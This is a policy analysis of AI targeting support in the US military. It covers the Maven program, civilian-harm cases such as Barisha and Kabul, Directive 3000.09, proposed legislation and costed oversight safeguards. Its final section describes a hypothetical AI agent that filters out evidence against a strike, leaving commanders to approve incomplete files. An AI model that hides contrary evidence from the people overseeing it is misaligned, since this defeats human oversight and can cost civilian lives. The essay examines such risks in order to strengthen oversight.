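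A wider investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism comes closer to measuring harm per legitimate target. It used Airwars data to review 884 US and coalition air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia from 2007 to May 2025. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that operations in the first months of Trump's second term killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant, the highest ratio under any president in the review. Maven had spread through the US military by then. But a few attacks can determine such a ratio, and the Pentagon has accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The investigators link the toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

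### The van at Barisha

Maven reportedly worked as intended in at least one strike that killed two men who were probably civilians. On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a van that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the van and killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right arm. Barakat says they were driving home from work at an olive press and did not know about the raid.

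General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said the van "displayed hostile intent" and came towards US forces, according to the American public radio station WFDD. In June 2020 the military's review concluded that the men had posed a threat because they ignored warning fire. An NPR investigation carried by Michigan Public (2023) found that the shots gave little warning. Troops had also fired two earlier volleys to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said the three of them saw neither.

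The military rejected the claim of civilian harm as "not credible", partly because the photographs lacked metadata, such as the time and place they were taken. Just Security's *A New Standard for Evidence of Civilian Harm* says the military appears never to have required metadata before. Autopsies found that both men died of shrapnel wounds, and a former Pentagon official matched photographs of the fragments to a rocket that US helicopters fire, according to Michigan Public (2020). This evidence shows who killed the men but not whether they were civilians. The only public evidence on that question is the testimony of Barakat and the relatives, who say the men were not fighters, and the military's inference from how the van moved. A driver who knew nothing of the raid might have driven the same way. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting but never released the results.

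Maven's detection would count as correct in an accuracy test, because there was a vehicle on the road. The commander had to judge separately, at night and in the middle of a raid, whether the people in it were dangerous. If nobody had noticed the van, it might have driven past, or it might have carried armed men towards the American troops, in which case detecting it would have saved lives. Software that finds more vehicles gives commanders more of these decisions to make, and if they wrongly judge the same share of vehicles to be hostile, more civilians will die.

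### Evidence that AI can spare civilians

Supporters can also cite cases. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson describes a farmer crossing a field whom US forces were about to target. An algorithm detected the farmer very quickly, while people needed about 40 seconds. They called off the strike in time, but in a faster operation the farmer could have been killed during those 40 seconds. Manson also says that early algorithms mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus. If a program often labels trees as people, staff may have stopped paying attention to its warnings by the time it detects a real farmer.

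One member of the Maven team wrote that the ten civilians killed by a drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google, while it was a Maven contractor, had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Whether that is true depends on what the software would have recognised. A warning about a child beside the car could have stopped the strike, but a box around the car would have added nothing, since the crew could already see the car. According to Kraus, a Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how".

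*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) specifies how AI could reduce that harm. It sorts thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen by what went wrong. In one, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked a place where there were civilians and friendly troops. Software could compare a pilot's aim point with the reported position of the threat and warn of a mismatch. An analysis this specific is a much better guide to what armed forces should build than a general promise of precision.

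However, a review of past mistakes can only identify deaths that software might have prevented. It does not measure what happens once a force has the software, when commanders may order more strikes or ignore the warnings. It also cannot show how often a program would raise a false alarm if it covers only harmful incidents. The US military could find out part of this by running current models on archived video of strikes that killed civilians, mixed with video of strikes that did not, and counting the warnings in each group. Both groups are necessary because a program that warned about every strike would catch every past mistake but would not help anyone decide which strikes to stop.

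## Rules for human oversight and what is known of their effect

A military could already run the test on archived video, but it is more likely to do so if someone has a duty to run it and act on the result. Rules on human oversight assign such duties and show what officials expect reviewers to do. They are weaker evidence of what reviewers actually do, because militaries publish very little about how they apply the rules.

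### What the American directive covers

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It dates from 2012 and requires weapons that act with some independence to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", so an officer who wants more time or a second source cannot cite a minimum from it. A single standard would be hard to write, since a missile aimed at a house calls for more thought than a gun that shoots down incoming rockets.

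An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before units receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this review. Under the directive, these include weapons that alert operators to potential targets or rank selected ones, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. Some supervised defensive weapons are also exempt. This exemption would probably cover a Patriot in automatic mode when it protects a base from missiles, even though a Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003.

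The directive applies only to weapons systems. Maven releases no weapon, so the Pentagon can treat it as exempt. General Donahue, one of Maven's main supporters, has agreed that it is a weapons system. If the Pentagon took the same view, Maven would presumably count as semi-autonomous. It would still not need the senior review, but the military would have to test it against opponents who try to deceive it, certify that its users understand its limits, and check it again when the software or its surroundings change. For a program that ranks targets, these duties would matter more than the senior review's three signatures.

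The directive comes closest to addressing the claim of objectivity in its list of ethical principles for AI. The Pentagon must take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" and test each system within well-defined uses. Testers who did both could discover that a model raises more false alarms in one district than in another. But neither principle requires them to compare the software with people on the same cases, which is necessary to check whether it is more objective.

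Much of the required testing aims to prevent "unintended engagements", in which a weapon strikes something its users did not intend to target. The strike on the school in Minab does not fit this definition neatly, because commanders meant to hit that building. A weapon could pass every such test and still destroy a school that had been mislabeled.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a bad weapon. After the 2023 update to Directive 3000.09, DOD officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

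Decision support falls under six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon issued in a 2021 memo. They call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but they are not binding. The Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials from ten different AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

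Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. That may be a good sign, because those teams had looked for risks. But ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a general estimate, and the officials were assessing their own work.

### The April doctrine and the overdue revision

The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 directly covers decision support and describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. NDTV, which carried Bloomberg's report on the unpublished text, writes that the doctrine also says the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages are in a new chapter on the future, so they describe an ambition and do not authorize units to act on it.

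Whether a reviewer must approve each strike or only monitors them determines what happens to the strikes the reviewer has no time to examine. Suppose a program proposes 40 strikes an hour, four of them wrong, and an officer can examine only 20, two of which are wrong. The officer is equally careful under either rule and catches both. If each strike needs approval, the 18 sound ones go ahead and the 20 unexamined ones wait. If the officer can only intervene, the unexamined strikes go ahead too, which adds 18 sound strikes and two wrong ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the wrong strikes would hit and what harm a delay would cause.

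The same doctrine warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law. The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. Bloomberg's account does not mention any requirement to measure over-reliance. The doctrine also suggests that AI may corroborate data by comparing several platforms, which works only if the platforms did not all copy the same record.

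A new version of Directive 3000.09 could have included the missing guidelines. In NSPM-11, his June memorandum on AI and national security, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and ordered a review every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a revised text, so the January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed in March as the latest, appears to remain in force.

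Officials have described the existing directive inaccurately. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". It permits such weapons, subject to review, and does not require a person to approve each strike.

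CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the revision cover software as well as munitions. It argues that the existing definition depends on who selects the target, so a program that picks targets and directs drones to them should count as an autonomous weapon even though it runs only on a server. This would close a gap as the software becomes more independent. It would not cover the officer who approves forty target nominations an hour, because a person still intervenes before each strike. To cover that case, the Pentagon would have to regulate how much a program influences the decision, which is harder to define than whether a person approved the strike.

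Trump's memorandum also gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. These methods could apply to decision support whether or not it counts as a weapon. But officials are to publish them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn whether they include a test of people using the software.

### Congress and the testing office

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, Oliverio reports. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the main bill on the subject, its version of the annual defence bill, in June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and require systems to let people supervise and stop them, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The committee also urges the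 Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Two provisions would produce evidence that is now missing. One would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the other would require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository. The repository could include, for example, a case in which a reviewer noticed before a strike that a nominated barracks was now a clinic. Investigators could then study more than the few errors that became scandals.

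The Senate text still relies on "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS notes that it does not specify what that judgment would involve. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the West Point study and worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role into law. A law would be harder to change than a directive, but if it leaves the key phrase undefined, an officer who spends 20 seconds on a file could claim to have complied.

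The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to consider many of the same issues when it updates its own directive. Congress had not settled the bill by early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the bill's support for a new autonomous warfare command was uncertain but does not mention the provisions on human judgement.

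The Senate committee would also give more work to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office would have to ensure that the systems function as expected against opponents who adapt. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Liang writes. Congress may restore the money, and testing would not necessarily fall by two-thirds, since the armed services also run tests. But this office has less reason than a program's own managers to want a good result. Under the existing directive, it also sets the standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service, and those data would show whether users' reliance on the weapon had changed.

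### International texts

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, and since 2016 a UN group of government experts has met in Geneva to discuss them. The group's draft of 18 December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that these weapons are used lawfully. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes the draft as a sign of broad agreement that people must exercise judgement, though governments disagree about what that involves. The group's mandate is limited to autonomous weapons, so, read strictly, it does not cover programs that only nominate targets.

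As of June 2025, no international forum was devoted to decision support, according to Blanchard and Bruun. They see three options for governments. Governments could add the subject to the Geneva talks, which would draw on years of expertise but might cover only the software that most resembles a weapon. They could start a separate process, which could cover much more but would need time to agree on terms and might produce conflicting rules. Or they could rely on general texts about military AI, which are easier to agree on because they contain few specific measures.

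At the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), governments produced a "Blueprint for Action", and in December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI. Both affirm that international law applies and that people remain responsible. A commission that grew out of the REAIM summits later warned that AI could erode human judgement in decisions to use force. The non-binding Political Declaration that the United States issued in 2023 is somewhat more practical. Governments that endorse it undertake to reduce unintended bias and to train users against automation bias. None of these texts sets an error rate or requires a government to show that its training worked.

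States party to Additional Protocol I must review whether each new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful. The ICRC argues that this duty covers both decision support built into a weapon platform and software that influences how a force uses its weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find that governments have not systematically addressed whether it does. A reviewer who accepted the ICRC's argument would have good reason to ask a supplier how often the program mistakes civilians for fighters, rather than rely on a promise that it is objective.

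### Six safeguards and their cost in time

A rule can require "judgement" without making people likely to exercise it. Six practical safeguards are meant to make it more likely, but most of the evidence for them is indirect and comes from laboratory tasks and past failures.

A minimum review time would prevent an officer from approving a target until, say, 15 minutes had passed. It would have ruled out the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described in Gaza. But the school in Minab was labeled a "guard facility", and rereading that label for 15 minutes would not have saved it. The delay can also let targets escape during a fight. If a launcher stays under a bridge for 20 minutes and staff find it after ten, it will leave before an officer can approve the strike. A force would need an exception for immediate threats and would have to watch how often commanders used it.

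In independent vetting, a second person checks the target using other sources, ideally before seeing the program's score or the first reviewer's opinion. Suppose 50 of 500 nominations are wrong and each reviewer catches 80% of errors. One reviewer would let through ten bad targets on average, while two working independently would let through two. The second check may catch nothing if both reviewers rely on the same outdated record, as at Minab. Vetting doubles the staff time, but the reviewers can work at the same time, so it need not delay an urgent strike by much.

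Showing uncertainty means printing, beside a score of 0.87, how often targets with similar scores proved correct and when somebody last checked the record. This takes seconds to read, but it helps only if the figures are accurate. The experimental Air Force program that reported 90 per cent confidence was right about a quarter of the time, so its display would have made the problem worse. To get accurate figures, a force has to compare old scores with what investigators later found. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's interface to give clear feedback on "system status", but a designer could satisfy that by showing only that the sensors are working.

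An override log records each acceptance and refusal, with the time taken and the reason. It would add the person's part in a decision to the Senate bill's records, which would explain the machine's part. War on the Rocks illustrates the value of such records with the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, after which investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Forces learn from such reviews. Logging takes perhaps a minute per target. It could do harm if commanders used the log to find out who refuses most often, because reviewers would then learn to accept.

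Training takes time before a war instead of during one. The experiments with cadets and the public leave its benefit uncertain, and a short course might increase reliance on AI. Practice on cases with planted errors seems more promising than lectures because it gives reviewers feedback they rarely get in real work. Staff who let software do the searching may lose the ability to check its results. A separate section of the Senate bill would have the Pentagon study whether AI weakens essential military skills.

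Joint testing measures the person and the program as a team. Software that is right 90 per cent of the time and analysts who are right 85 per cent of the time might reach 95 per cent together if each catches the other's mistakes. They might also stay at 90 per cent if the analysts agree with everything the software produces. Testing them separately cannot show which of these happens. Davidovic recommends joint tests, and Directive 3000.09 lists faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. Joint testing is the only one of the six safeguards that would test a claim of objectivity, provided that the same staff also did the task without the software. A force can do most of the testing in peacetime, then mix a few cases with known answers into the daily work.

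The table shows the effect of adding the time-consuming safeguards one after another, assuming a force has 20 reviewers who work 12-hour shifts and do nothing else.

| Procedure | Targets reviewed per day |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, six minutes per target | 2,400 |
| Minimum of 15 minutes | 960 |
| And a second, independent reviewer | 480 |
| And one minute each to record the reasons | 450 |
| And one planted test case in every 20 | 428 |
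| And one working day in ten for training | 385 |

Together, the safeguards cut the team's output by 84 per cent. The team could still review 385 candidates a day, more than the roughly 340 targets that US forces struck per day on average in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. If each strike required reviewing five candidates, the force would need about 88 reviewers, which seems few for a command with thousands of Maven users. The safeguards would be far harder to reconcile with the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, or with the first day's 1,000 strikes unless staff had reviewed most of those targets beforehand.

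### AI agents and the final approval

All of these safeguards depend on a reviewer being able to learn enough about a target to disagree with the program. Davidovic argues that AI agents undermine this ability. Such an agent uses a language model to divide a goal into steps, operate tools such as databases or drones, and choose the next action based on the results.

A commander might ask an AI agent to find drone workshops in a town. The agent chooses which buildings to observe, how to weigh conflicting reports and when to consult a person. It may accept a less certain identification because of a stored note that tree shade misled a sensor last week. It may also filter out an intercepted call about bread deliveries as irrelevant. The commander then receives a tidy file on a warehouse, reads it carefully and approves the strike. If the warehouse is a bakery, what the agent left out explains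 the mistake far better than how carefully the commander read the file.

Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it helps explain why a force struck one target and not another. She compares an officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police withheld a solid alibi. The prosecutor made the formal decision, but the police had largely determined it by choosing which evidence the prosecutor saw.

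Defenders of final human approval can argue that people also exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that an agent which revises its own plan may act in ways that neither its developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain. No person could follow so many steps in real time, so a supervisor would need another AI system, and would then be judging whether that system had checked the agent rather than judging the target itself.

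The argument has limits, because commanders have always depended on staff who select what they see, and few people would call every general's approval empty for that reason. But a commander can question an analyst, who made a human judgement and can answer for it. The comparison with the prosecutor also suggests a remedy. Many legal systems oblige prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the defence, and a force could similarly require an agent to attach any evidence it found against a nomination. Davidovic also concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents, though the Pentagon at least intends to use them. In June its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, announced a "network of AI agents" that would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reports.

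The essay in War on the Rocks accepts much of the diagnosis. It argues that Western forces cannot maintain their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it rather than abandon it. Under its proposal, allied governments would agree now on which judgements humans must make, and a second AI system would challenge the first. It argues that this would require more trust in the technology than governments are comfortable with. It also argues that commanders have strong reason to want such checks, because they can lose their careers or their liberty over a wrong strike. In the Minab case, however, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was out of date, which gives some reason to doubt that argument.

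Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic and also wants new controls, such as fixed rules that no language model interprets. The remaining disagreement is about how much human approval adds. Davidovic thinks relying on approval where it cannot work distracts from better protections, while the War on the Rocks essay argues that redesigned procedures can make it substantive again.

Having people read a random sample of the items an AI agent discards would help show whether it regularly discards evidence against a strike. If one discarded item in 100 contained a good reason not to strike, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At two minutes per item, reading the sample would take ten hours, which a staff could manage every week but not for every target. The check would therefore prevent a particular mistaken strike only if the evidence against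 it happened to be in the sample.
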